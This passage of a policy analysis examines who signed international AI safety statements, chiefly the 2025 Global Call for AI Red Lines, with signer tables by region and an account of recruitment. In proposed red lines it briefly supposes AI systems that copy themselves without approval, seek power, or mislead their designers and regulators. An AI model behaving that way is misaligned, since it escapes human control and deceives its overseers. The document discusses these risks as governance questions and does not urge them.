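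The gaps in membership matter more if governments read the statements. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's report on the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS's results as a reference for their policies. Zhang is a founder of the series and gave no examples, so this is weak evidence of influence. If he is right, the organizers can't defend the membership by saying the meetings are only private conversations among scientists.

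One defense of IDAIS is that it was never supposed to be the only forum. Guest and colleagues say that a range of complementary dialogues could be valuable, and others do exist. But ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial expert dialogues, and all 12 are between China and the West. More dialogues of that kind would not give countries such as Nigeria any more say.

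Another reply is that the signers have asked for the interests of other countries to be protected. The Beijing statement calls for multilateral institutions that govern advanced AI "safely and inclusively" and for its benefits to be shared broadly. This covers how a future system would treat other countries but gives them no part in designing it. Guest and Williams suggest that American and Chinese experts discuss how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to "third countries" while still sharing the benefits, though those countries would presumably want to take part in that discussion.

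The guide recommends that organizers consider inviting people from more countries, mostly because participants and outsiders would then be less likely to see the meeting as a contest between the United States and China. Still, this advice seriously weakens any claim that the format requires the present membership. The Venice meeting included a former president of Ireland, two Singaporeans and four employees of the Safe AI Forum, and two or three AI researchers from India, Brazil or South Africa would not have made it unmanageable. The argument for starting with the leading powers justifies a large American and Chinese presence, but it does not explain why nobody from the Global South was included.

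### From the Beijing red lines to the Global Call

The IDAIS signers in Beijing proposed five red lines. Under the first four, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, take actions that unduly increase its own power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. The fifth rules out systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four.

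At least three of the 24 Beijing signers later signed the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines, which has a broader group of signers. *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*, a report by the civil society digital policy project CADE, names Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as signers, and Ya-Qin Zhang is also on the call's list. Russell's research center, which had helped host the Ditchley meeting, was one of the call's organizers.

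## Who signed the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines

Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in New York on 22 September 2025, in a speech at the UN's high-level meeting for its 80th anniversary. The text, about 200 words long, warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and make many dangers worse, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and human rights violations. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. A year after the launch, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) was still asking governments to open negotiations. The two nonprofits that manage the call helped issue that statement.

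The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* page offers examples of red lines without endorsing any in particular. Some limit what people may do with AI, such as running mass surveillance. Others limit the AI systems themselves, for example by banning ones that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the OECD's AI policy site, uses surveillance to show the difference between banning a use of AI and banning a behavior. A ban on the use forbids anyone from deploying a system to spy on a street, even if the system could do it. A ban on the behavior requires the developer to build a system that won't do it even when a user asks. The ban on behavior is much harder to comply with, and the explainer says developers of many current language models probably can't prove compliance.

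Because the text is this loose, a group in Nepal that works on children's safety online and a researcher in London who worries about losing control of AI could both find their concern in it. The 2023 statement mentioned only extinction, and the scientists' red lines from Beijing left out surveillance. If subject matter had been the main thing keeping people in the Global South from signing earlier statements, the Global Call should have attracted noticeably more of them.

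### The totals and the names behind them

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) reported more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organizations as signatories at the launch. The OECD explainer and AI Safety Türkiye's *Global Call for Red Lines* give a lower figure of more than 50 organizations, probably because they used an older number. By mid-2026 the call's front page advertised more than 300 prominent figures and more than 90 organizations.

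About 744 people have signed, far more than the organizers' figure of "300+". The front page shows 65 headline signers with their portraits. On 13 May 2026, a separate page, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, listed another 227 people under "Initial Signatories" and about 452 more under "All Signatories", after removing two duplicates. The headline and initial signers together number 292, so the "300+" seems to exclude most of the 452, who largely signed through the open form.

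"Later signers" is a convenient but inexact name for that last group. It includes Edetaen Ojo, who heads the Nigerian organization Media Rights Agenda, although the organization's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’* announced his signature together with the launch totals. The initial group may also have grown since September 2025, given that the organizers claimed only "more than 200" people then.

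The table places organizations by their headquarters. The doubtful cases include people who hold a second post in the Global South and people at small companies or groups that are hard to locate.

| | Headline signers | Other initial signers | Later signers | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 65 | 227 | about 452 | 100 |
| Africa | 3 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
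| Developing Asia and the Middle East | 0 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Global South, clear cases | 6 (9%) | 11 (5%) | 36 (8%) | 16 (16%) |
| Global South, with doubtful cases | 7 (11%) | 14 (6%) | about 60 (13%) | 17 (17%) |
| Mainland China | 4 (6%) | 5 or 6 (2–3%) | 4 (1%) | 4 (4%) |
| Borderline places | 1 (2%) | 7 (3%) | about 30 (7%) | at least 3 (3%) |

Every group has a larger Southern share than the 4% on the 2023 statement, though the difference is slight for the initial signers. Overall, between 53 and 81 of the 744 people (7% to 11%) work in the Global South. If China and all the borderline places are counted as Southern, the shares are 17% for the headline signers, 10% for the other initial signers, 15% for the later signers and 23% for the organizations.

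The Global South and China are still underrepresented relative to their shares of world population. The Global South's representation ratio is about 0.15 among the headline signers on the front page, meaning it has about a seventh of the signers its population would suggest. Its ratio is about 0.08 among the other initial signers and 0.26 among organizations. China's ratios for the same three groups are about 0.35, 0.13 and 0.23.

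### Headline signers

| Signer | Country | Listed role | Place among the 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juan Manuel Santos | Colombia | Former president, chair of The Elders | 2 |
| Maria Ressa | United States or Philippines | Professor at Columbia University, head of Rappler | 3 |
| Francisco Sagasti | Peru | Former president | 6 |
| Gustavo Béliz | Argentina | Former minister, chair of the Economic and Social Council | 31 |
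| Gbenga Sesan | Nigeria | Head of Paradigm Initiative, a digital rights group | 33 |
| Rachel Adams | South Africa | Head of the Global Center on AI Governance | 40 |
| Adetola Salau | Nigeria | Special adviser to the education minister | 41 |

Ressa, whom the default rule places at Columbia, accounts for the difference between six and seven. Without her, no headline signer comes from developing Asia, which has more than two billion people even without China.

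The order of names on the 2025 call makes the Global South look better represented than it is. Santos, Ressa and Sagasti are among the first six, whereas the first 50 names on the 2023 statement's page in January 2026 included nobody from the Global South. The first Chinese headline signer, Ya-Qin Zhang, is 17th, followed by Andrew Yao at 27th, Yi Zeng at 30th and Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, at 46th. The organizers evidently listed Nobel laureates and former presidents first, which places signers from Colombia and Peru above those from China.

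Southern signers are less prominent in other parts of the presentation. The front page quotes eight signers, and Ressa is the only one with any post in the Global South. The launch press release names 18 signers, including those it quotes, and only Santos and Ressa could be counted as Southern. Its phrase "unprecedented range of signatories" refers to professions, which include economics, human rights and diplomacy as well as AI science. Like the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the organizers said more about the signers' occupations than about their countries.

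Most of the other headline signers split between North America (28) and Europe (24). The North American figure includes two people from The Future Society, which works on both sides of the Atlantic. Italy has six signers, the same as the default count for the entire Global South. They are Enrico Letta, Giorgio Parisi, Anna Ascani, Maria Chiara Carrozza, Riccardo Valentini and Brando Benifei.

The organizers reported nine former heads of state and ministers among the signers at the launch and 11 by mid-2026. Ten headline signers list such a post. Three of them (Santos, Sagasti and Béliz) are from the Global South, all from Latin America. Six are European, and the tenth is Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The eleventh may be Saša Zelenika, a former deputy science minister of Croatia, or Stéphane Dion, a former Canadian foreign minister who appears among the later signers, neither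 of whom is from the Global South.

Judging by the listed roles, no former president, prime minister or minister from Africa or South Asia has signed. Baburam Bhattarai of Nepal, the only former head of government from the Global South on the 2023 list, isn't on this one. The nearest African equivalent is Salau, an adviser to a serving minister. Such an adviser may well have more practical influence than a president who left office years ago, but the signature is less useful for publicity.

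(Béliz's entry also describes him as a former "Governor of Argentina", which is puzzling because only Argentina's provinces have governors. He counts as a former minister either way.)

### The other initial signers

The Southern share is lowest here. Eleven of the 227 clearly work in the Global South.

| Country | Signers |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Edson Prestes (Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul), Christopher Loureiro Kapáz (Chamber of Deputies) |
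| India | Urvashi Aneja (Digital Futures Lab), Abhik Chaudhuri (Tata Consultancy Services) |
| Nigeria | Victor Oshodi (AAAI-Nigeria), Grace Akinfoyewa (Lagos State Ministry of Education) |
| Indonesia | Abdul Rahman Ma'mun (Magnitude Indonesia) |
| Kenya | Linda Bonyo (Lawyers Hub) |
| Philippines | Alexander Flor (University of the Philippines) |
| Senegal | Jean Aloise Ndiaye (Supreme Court) |
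| Tanzania | Peter Mmbando (Digital Agenda for Tanzania Initiative) |

Three more signers could be counted, which would bring the total to 14. Ed Tsoi and Lyantoniette Chua run AI Safety Asia, a regional organization without an obvious home country. Jimena Viveros, who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, lists her own firm, which is hard to assign to a country.

Only two of these signers, Prestes and Flor, have university posts. The others include a judge, an official in a state education ministry and the heads of several nonprofits. By contrast, 20 of the 27 Southern signers of 2023 were current or retired academics. Flor and the Brazilian diplomat Eugenio Vargas Garcia, who is among the later signers, are the only two of those 27 who signed again in 2025.

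Five of the initial signers work in mainland China: Jie Tang, the founder of the AI company Z.ai; Brian Tse of Concordia AI; Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI; and Xianyuan Zhan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University. Yuyin Liu of the Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association may be a sixth, but might be better classified under Hong Kong. Two signers work in South Korea, two in the Gulf states, and one each in Singapore, Taiwan and Georgia.

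The rest work overwhelmingly in North America and Europe. By a rough count, 92 are in the United States or Canada and 94 are in Europe, including the United Kingdom. Half the signers of the 2023 statement came from the United States, so the American share has fallen since then, but the Western share has not fallen much.

The launch coverage made something of the signers from inside the industry. The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN* mentioned scientists at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside the Nobel laureates. Counting current employees by their first listed post gives these numbers:

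| Company | Headline signers | Other initial signers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 16 |
| Google, other units | 0 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 4 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 39 |

None of the 43 lists a workplace in the Global South, and neither do the handful of Google, Microsoft and Meta employees among the later signers. Most of them give a job title and no city, and Google and Microsoft both have large offices in India, so some could still work in the Global South. The 2023 statement had at least one identifiable such signer, Jason Hickey at Google Research in Accra. Chaudhuri's employer, Tata Consultancy Services, is a huge Indian technology company, but it mainly provides services to other businesses. Outside North America and Europe, the clearest AI developers among the initial signers are Tang of Z.ai and Ethan Tu of Taiwan AI Labs.

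### Organizations

The front page has 101 entries for organizations, one of them a duplicate. Sixteen of the 100 organizations are clearly from the Global South.

| Country | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | Paradigm Initiative, Centre for Information Technology and Development, Tech Hive Advisory, Africa Tech for Development Initiative |
| India | Digital Futures Lab, Future Shift Labs, Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law |
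| Nepal | Center for Media Research, ChildSafeNet |
| Bangladesh | Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication |
| Brazil | Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (LAPIN) |
| Colombia | Fundación Gabo |
| Gambia | Gambia Participates |
| Mexico | C Minds |
| Thailand | Manushya Foundation |
| Vietnam | AI Safety Vietnam |

A seventeenth, eScire, appears to be a Mexican company. Media Rights Agenda would be another if the organizers had listed it. According to its announcement, Ojo signed for both himself and the organization, but the site lists only him. Other organizations, from any region, may be missing in the same way.

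AI Safety Vietnam is the only one of the 16 with AI safety in its name. Most of the others work on digital rights, media or technology policy, and some predate open letters about AI by many years, such as Fundación Gabo, the journalism foundation that Gabriel García Márquez set up. The Western organizations include many more AI safety specialists, some of them tiny, such as the media project The Inside View and campus groups from Georgia Tech and Wisconsin. Each of these counts as much as Paradigm Initiative, which operates in several African countries. Weighting the organizations by staff or membership might well raise the Southern share above 16%.

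Six of the 16 organizations also have a leader or staff member among the individual signers, and Paradigm Initiative has two, Sesan and Bridgette Ndlovu. Adding the 53 clearly Southern individuals to the 16 organizations to get 69 Southern signers would therefore count several small organizations twice.

China's four organizations are the Beijing Academy of AI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai. None is a rights group like those from Nigeria and Thailand. China and the Global South have similar numbers of organizations on the list relative to population, but their signatures are useful for different reasons. Z.ai's signature suggests that a company able to build advanced AI might accept limits, while the one from Gambia Participates is evidence of interest in red lines well outside the AI industry.

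### Later signers

The open form is meant for people and organizations of some standing, but the organizers have been lenient. The roughly 452 later signers include five members of the European Parliament and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award. They also include at least three school pupils, a corporal in a French fire service, and someone listed as an excavator operator and former journalist in Quebec. Of all the groups of signers, this one comes closest to showing who heard about the call and cared enough to sign.

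About 70 of the later signers work in France, nearly twice as many as the 36 who clearly work in the Global South. Italy and Germany have about 30 each, so the three countries together account for more than a quarter of the later signers. France's lead is unsurprising because CeSIA, one of the lead organizers, is in Paris. Word of mouth probably helped too, since five of the German signers are at Heidelberg University.

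Turkey is the most unusual case. Between 16 and 21 later signers work there, compared with nine in all of Africa and five in India. Eleven of the clear cases appear within 30 consecutive names, so if the site adds names roughly in order, most of the signers in Turkey joined at about the same time. AI Safety Türkiye had signed as an organization and published an explanation of the call for people in the country, which named the Turkish-born Nobel laureate Daron Acemoğlu among the first signers it mentioned. This may have prompted some of the signatures, but the list isn't enough to confirm it.

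Counting the clear cases from Turkey as part of the Global South would raise the Southern share of later signers from 8% to 12%. It would not change the headline or initial figures, because neither group includes anyone with an affiliation in Turkey.

Of the 36 signers clearly from the South, six are from Brazil, five each from Mexico and India, and three from Nigeria. Vargas Garcia signed as Brazil's tech ambassador. Other signers include the deputy chair of South Africa's statistics council, a Catholic priest in Cebu, and students in Manipal and Hyderabad. Mexico is better represented here than anywhere else on the site. It has no headline signer and no certain initial signer, but it has three later signers from universities and research institutes.

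China's share falls from 6% of the headline names to 1% of the later ones, while the Southern share stays about the same. The four later signers from China are a professor in Guangzhou, a teacher at a university in Guizhou, the founder of a Beijing law firm and a company manager in Tianjin. China's presence on the Global Call therefore seems to depend heavily on a small circle of well-known people.

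### Large countries with few signers

Across all three groups of individuals, India and Nigeria have seven signers each, although India has about six times as many people. Brazil has eight. Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, and Pakistan have two each, and both of Pakistan's signers work for the same company. An organization from Bangladesh signed, but no individual did.

No signer clearly works in Ethiopia, Egypt, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Iran or Russia, which together have nearly 600 million people. The only identifiable signers in the Arab world are two in Morocco and a few in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. One or two signers at companies whose location is unclear might work in a country that otherwise has none, but that country would still have very few signers.

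Outside the Global South, Japan has only four signers despite its large AI research community. One of the four counts for Japan only because Hitachi has its headquarters there.

### Why the Southern share varies so much

The Southern share is about 16% among organizations and 9% among headline signers, but only 5% among the other initial signers. The gap between the two groups of individuals would have vanished if three of the six Southern headline signers had declined. The gap between organizations and initial signers is much harder to attribute to a few chance invitations.

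The share of initial signers who work in the Global South is low largely because of the academics and the staff of big AI companies. About 80 of the 227 initial signers are academics, and two of those work in the Global South. None of the 39 employees of big AI companies do. Of the remaining 108 or so, who include officials, nonprofit leaders, writers and business people, nine (8%) clearly work in the Global South.

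Support from the Global South came through politics and civil society, while support from China came mostly through science. The headline signers on the front page fit the same pattern. All six from the Global South are among the roughly 29 headline signers who are neither academics nor AI company employees, and they make up about a fifth of that group. All four from China come from universities or research institutes.

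The organizers also had more control over the front page than over who signed through colleagues or the form. Up to half of the first six names are from the Global South, compared with at most about one in nine of all 744 people who signed. A campaign aimed at UN diplomats has legitimate reasons to put a Colombian and a Peruvian president near the top, but a diplomat who read only those six names could overestimate the South's share of the signers.

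The shortage of Southern academics is a more serious problem than the overall share of Southern signers for anyone citing the call as evidence of what scientists think. A Nigerian official can point to four Nigerian organizations that want red lines, but very few of the signers are AI researchers working in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Several of those signed later, including Eduardo Morales of Mexico's INAOE research institute and Nayat Sánchez Pi, head of the Chilean branch of the French computer science institute Inria.

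## How the organizers of the Global Call found signers

The organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines thank contributors by task on an acknowledgements page. They name someone who recruited Italian signers and someone who helped approach AI companies, but nobody whose task was to find signers in Africa, Latin America or Asia. That may partly explain why Italy has as many headline signers as the whole Global South.

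### The organizers and their partners

The project began at CeSIA, a small Paris group that was less than a year old in February 2025. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, drafted the first versions and coordinated the main supporters until July 2025, when The Future Society became a partner. The Future Society dates from 2014, has staff in several parts of the world and regularly advises American and European policymakers. It probably brought contacts in government and civil society that CeSIA lacked.

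The third organizer, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, seems to have contributed mostly its reputation. Its founder, Stuart Russell, and its director, Mark Nitzberg, endorsed the project early, but neither appears under recruitment on the page of thanks. Russell did help explain the idea. Segerie's CV (2026) lists an article with Russell on the OECD's AI policy site, which is the explainer that distinguishes banning a use of AI from banning a behavior. The explainer is therefore the campaign's own account of red lines, although it appears on the OECD's site.

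In their launch release, the organizers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines also mention 20 partner organizations, without naming them. On their page of thanks, they name four partners who commented on the text: Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, the Future of Life Institute in the United States, ControlAI in London and SaferAI in Paris. Some of the other 16 may be in the Global South, but neither document indicates this.

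Several advisers had worked on earlier statements or with their signers. Adam Khoja, whom the organizers describe as the statement lead at the Center for AI Safety, advised on strategy. So did Fynn Heide, whose Safe AI Forum runs the dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists. Two founders of those dialogues, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, are among the four Chinese headline signers. Heide could easily have introduced them to the organizers, although they thank Heide only for advice. The organizers don't credit any adviser with introducing African or Latin American scientists.

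### From the Paris summit to the launch

In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit, and CeSIA helped organize a symposium on AI safety there with talks by Russell and Yoshua Bengio. Segerie drafted the call the same month. Some colleagues thought the whole project would take ten days, but it took seven months.

The organizers chose red lines partly because the idea had done well in surveys. An article in the *Civil society* section of the OECD's AI policy site presents the call as a response to growing agreement, citing a consultation with thousands of citizens and experts before the summit and a poll of civil society. Red lines were also the most popular option in a survey by Tereza Zoumpalova and Caroline Jeanmaire comparing possible policies. These results are decent evidence of what people who follow AI policy wanted, but weak evidence of opinion in places like Lagos or Lima.

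The team then tested drafts on a long list of readers, most of them AI safety specialists in Europe or the United States. Participants in ML4Good, a series of AI safety training camps that Segerie founded, also commented on them. ML4Good has run camps in Latin America, so a few of these participants may have come from there.

Recruitment itself was a joint effort, and some of the credits match the finished list quite closely.

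| Recruiting task | People credited | What the published lists contain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the key signers | Florent Berthet and Manuel Bimich | 65 headline signers |
| Italy | Delfina Belli | 6 headline signers |
| AI companies | Felix Dorn, with help from signers such as Fabien Roger at Anthropic and Tom Schaul and Ian Goodfellow at Google DeepMind | 9 Anthropic and 17 Google DeepMind employees among the headline and initial signers |
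| Policymakers and civil society | Niki Iliadis and Anoush Tatevossian | Most of the signers from the Global South |
| Maria Ressa | Arthur Grimonpont | A headline signer who announced the call at the UN |
| Africa, Latin America or Asia as a region | Nobody | 17 people clearly from the Global South among the headline and initial signers |

The table doesn't show who persuaded whom. Some of the Italians might have signed without Belli, for instance. But colleagues were asking colleagues at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which probably helps explain why so many people there signed. An engineer in London or San Francisco was likely to know someone who had already signed, but a machine learning researcher in Kampala probably wasn't.

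The Future Society, where Iliadis works, also had little time to find signers. It joined in July, less than three months before the launch, and had to reach ministries and civil society organizations around the world. Two fellows from SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, helped with signers in the final phase. On a deadline like that, recruiters tend to start with people they are already in touch with.

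### Leaving out "extinction"

The Global Call doesn't contain the word "extinction", which is central to the 2023 statement. Segerie explained on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, that the team hesitated for a long time before deciding to drop the word, because it "would have prevented most of the heads of state and organizations from signing".

The call warns instead about losing meaningful human control over AI. Segerie argued that a loss of control would come before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so campaigning against it also works against those outcomes. Advisers and early signers had told the team that policymakers and the public found loss of control more concrete.

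Segerie gave no example of a leader who had refused, and one reader asked whether "prevented" meant only that the word would put people off. It doesn't put off every former leader, since Kersti Kaljulaid of Estonia and Baburam Bhattarai of Nepal both signed the 2023 sentence, which is almost entirely about extinction.

The argument is more convincing for organizations. A press freedom group can more easily justify to its board signing a text about disinformation and human rights than one about the end of humanity. When Media Rights Agenda announced that it had joined, it quoted the call's whole list of dangers, which includes disinformation and human rights violations. Even AI Safety Türkiye, a specialist group, wrote about cybercrime, biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and assured readers that it did not want to halt AI development.

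The Global South's share of individual signers rose from about 4% on the 2023 list to between 7% and 11% on this one. It is hard to tell whether the softer wording contributed to the increase, because the recruiters also changed and signers were now requesting something specific from governments.

Some LessWrong readers were disappointed by the omission. Others agreed with it, either because they thought extinction was too speculative to persuade outsiders or because they thought an open-ended text would let the people who will negotiate the red lines feel that their views count. The more detailed objections were about the red lines themselves.

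One reader thought the most important red line should be superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans, and worried that leaving it off the list of examples would make the subject look unserious. Segerie replied that the proposed ban on self-improving AI covers the systems that would lead to superintelligence, but the reader was not satisfied. AI companies already use AI to write code and evaluate models, so a ban would have to specify how much automation is too much, and a company could meet a weak rule by having an employee approve whatever the AI proposes. The call leaves this hard problem to future negotiators.

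Another objection was that the bans on self-replication and on systems that can't be shut down might cover harmless software, such as programs that solve problems by copying and varying candidate solutions. A fellow reader answered that such a program keeps its copies inside itself and can be switched off by anyone, unlike a system that spreads across the internet.

The choice of precedents also drew criticism. The organizers had cited the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but the treaty had no way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons program after signing. Segerie accepted the point, said it was why the call asks for enforcement and verification, and offered to look into adding a caveat to the campaign's FAQ. By July 2026 the organizers had added the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors oversaw the destruction of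 more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. They still cited the biological treaty without mentioning the Soviet violations.

The objection closest to the charge of elitism came from a reader who didn't think a Nobel Prize or a presidency showed that someone understood AI. The reader also distrusted the UN and wanted change to start with ordinary people who stop using the technology. Segerie answered that reaching ordinary people takes publicity, and that the campaign had already produced 250 mentions and articles in the mass media. Segerie added that surveys suggested many ordinary people already opposed AI, but nothing seemed to be happening as a result.

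That is a reasonable defense of recruiting famous people, but it leaves open where they should be famous. The seven media outlets that Segerie's CV lists as covering the call are all American, British or French. If the purpose of famous signers is to get news coverage, names that editors in Jakarta and Cairo would recognize were also useful, but the organizers found very few.

### Routes to signers in the Global South

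In their launch release, published answers to questions and page of thanks, the organizers set no target or quota for any region and don't explain how they reached most of the Southern signers. Much of what follows is therefore inferred from the posts that signers hold. A shared membership shows only that a request could have reached someone that way.

Ressa is the exception. The organizers credit Grimonpont, CeSIA's head of editorial work, with pitching the project to Ressa, so the approach came directly from Paris. The most likely route to Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia is The Elders, which Santos chairs. Mary Robinson of Ireland, another headline signer, is also a member, and one of them may have brought in the other. However, The Elders did not sign as an organization, and the page of thanks doesn't mention it.

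A few more signers probably came through UN and UNESCO contacts. Tatevossian, who handled outreach to policymakers and civil society, is a former UN employee, according to CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding proposal from late 2025. Francisco Sagasti of Peru holds a UNESCO chair. Edson Prestes of Brazil lists membership of a UN panel on digital cooperation, and Jimena Viveros, whose country is hard to assign, served on the UN's advisory body on AI. People in such posts are easy to find and used to such requests. They are also a small group that governments or UN officials had already selected.

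The organizers seem to have found the most signers through digital rights groups, at least among organizations. Gbenga Sesan of Paradigm Initiative sits on the leadership panel of the UN's Internet Governance Forum, and Edetaen Ojo of Media Rights Agenda belongs to the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that support internet freedom. Campaigners from many countries meet through bodies like these. It is also plausible that signers in Nigeria told each other about the call, since four organizations and seven individuals there signed, and Media Rights Agenda mentioned Sesan and the ministerial adviser Adetola Salau in its announcement.

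News of the call reached more of civil society than signed it. CIVICUS, a global civil society alliance, interviewed Gabriel Wang of AI4NGO in *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. AI4NGO helps nonprofits use AI and wants to bring excluded voices into policy debates. Wang explained the call sympathetically and at length. Neither CIVICUS nor AI4NGO is among the organizations listed on the call's front page.

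Local AI safety groups were another route to signers. The best-documented case is AI Safety Türkiye, whose explanation of the call may have prompted some of the signatures from Turkey. AI Safety Vietnam and the two heads of AI Safety Asia also signed. ML4Good may have helped in Latin America through its former students, though the organizers don't link any particular signer there to an ML4Good camp in their accounts.

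The organizers also credit the people who translated the call into Spanish, Portuguese, Swahili, German, Italian and Japanese. The translations were an effort to reach people outside Europe, but somebody still had to share them. Among the headline and initial signers, only Linda Bonyo in Kenya and Peter Mmbando in Tanzania work in the two countries where Swahili is most widely used.

The organizers had no comparable way to reach university researchers. They don't mention the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine learning researchers, which would have been an obvious place to ask for help. The lack of such a route probably explains the shortage of academics from the Global South better than a lack of interest does, although only a record of who was invited could confirm this.

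### The signature form

Anyone without an invitation could apply through the form on the front page of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The applicant chooses whether to sign as an individual or an organization and then confirms by email, which can take up to 48 hours. The form doesn't define its criterion of "significant standing or achievement."

A requirement like this filters people twice. Applicants first decide whether they are important enough, and some who would have passed will not try. Reviewers then judge each applicant's standing, which is easier when the applicant is a professor at Oxford than when they head a small institute in a country the reviewers don't know. Both effects could work against people in poorer countries, who are less likely to have a famous employer.

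The second filter, the team's review, can't have been very strict, because the Global Call for AI Red Lines lists students, freelancers and schoolteachers among its later signers. It may mostly catch jokes and false names. Nobody outside the team knows how many people the review rejected or how many the wording discouraged.

The available numbers suggest that the form was not the main obstacle for people in the Global South. Between 8% and 13% of the later signers work there, and most of them probably used the form. The share is 5% or 6% among the initial signers below the headline names, most of whom the organizers or their contacts had approached. People from the Global South were somewhat better represented when they could come forward themselves, though they still had to hear about the call first.

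### Outreach since the launch

Three days after Ressa's speech, the organizers presented the call at a UN event run by AI Safety Connect, whose founders, Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, also co-founded The Future Society. *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that ministers or senior officials from Finland, South Korea, Singapore and India gave opening remarks, and that the panelists included government officials from Singapore, Canada and Brazil. None of the four opening speakers has signed the call. Officials can discuss red lines in public much more easily than they can endorse a text that sets a deadline for their own government to act.

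The organizers have since moved from collecting names to persuading governments. They report having been in contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and having held six workshops in five countries within six months. The first was in New York in October 2025, followed by one each in London, Singapore and Delhi and two in Paris. None was in Africa or Latin America, and Delhi was the only location in the Global South as defined here.

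Governments from the Global South attended. The organizers name Brazil and India among the participants, along with the EU, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. They name no African government, but they also don't list the twenty-odd countries whose diplomats they have met, so African diplomats may have taken part in those conversations.

According to the organizers, the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This overstates the workshops' independence, since the same campaign was behind all of them. The campaign had already used the first four subjects as examples at the launch, and had warned of large-scale manipulation, including of children, in the text of the call. Mass surveillance, another of the launch examples,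 is missing from the six, even though the organizers point out that all 193 UNESCO member states have backed a ban on using AI for it. That is a significant omission for the digital rights groups that make up much of the call's Southern support.

UNESCO now provides a more permanent setting for work on red lines, through a subgroup of its network of civil society organizations and academics working on AI ethics. The subgroup has spent several months collecting and refining possible red lines. It could let Southern organizations help write them, which they could not do by signing the call, but it cannot commit governments to them.

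According to CeSIA's funding proposal, the organizers wanted a "champion state" to take the matter to the UN General Assembly, and considered France ideal because it held the G7 presidency in 2026 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The first $150,000 would pay for a workshop in Singapore, an event in Delhi, advice on lobbying at the UN, and two or three trips to New York and Geneva, where nearly every country has diplomats. If geopolitical tensions got in the way, they would fall back on a coalition of the G7 and "like-minded democracies", which would leave out much of the Global South.

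The proposal also advertised "10 former heads of state" among the signers, but only four of the ten headline signers in that category had been presidents or prime ministers. At the launch, the organizers correctly described the group as former heads of state or ministers.

The Global Call asks for an agreement that is already operational by the end of 2026. In their answers to common questions, the organizers describe a more modest goal for that date, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to start them.

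The organizers had hoped states would endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026, the first big opportunity to do so. In *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, a newsletter published the following week, CeSIA complained that the final declaration used the word "voluntary" 15 times and created no legal obligations. It partly blamed the United States, whose representative, Michael Kratsios, had totally rejected global governance of AI, but argued that other countries could proceed anyway. The organizers cite the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which middle powers and civil society achieved without the largest military powers.

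A year after the launch, the organizers were still asking governments to open negotiations, so an operational agreement by 31 December is practically out of reach. The modest version would need at least a government sponsor, and as of July the organizers had not named one in their account of their progress.

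## Letters open to the public: the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement

The Global Call's form was meant for people of some standing, but the Future of Life Institute set no such condition for its two mass letters, the March 2023 call for a six-month pause and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Both have far more signers than the Global Call, but nobody seems to know where most of them live. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* gives signature totals for letters going back to 2015 but no breakdown by country, and no outside researcher appears to have published one.

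### Collecting and checking signatures

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry in the weeks before it published the pause letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that institute staff wrote the text in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of the letter when asked to sign it, so most signers had little say in the wording, whether they worked in Johannesburg or Boston.

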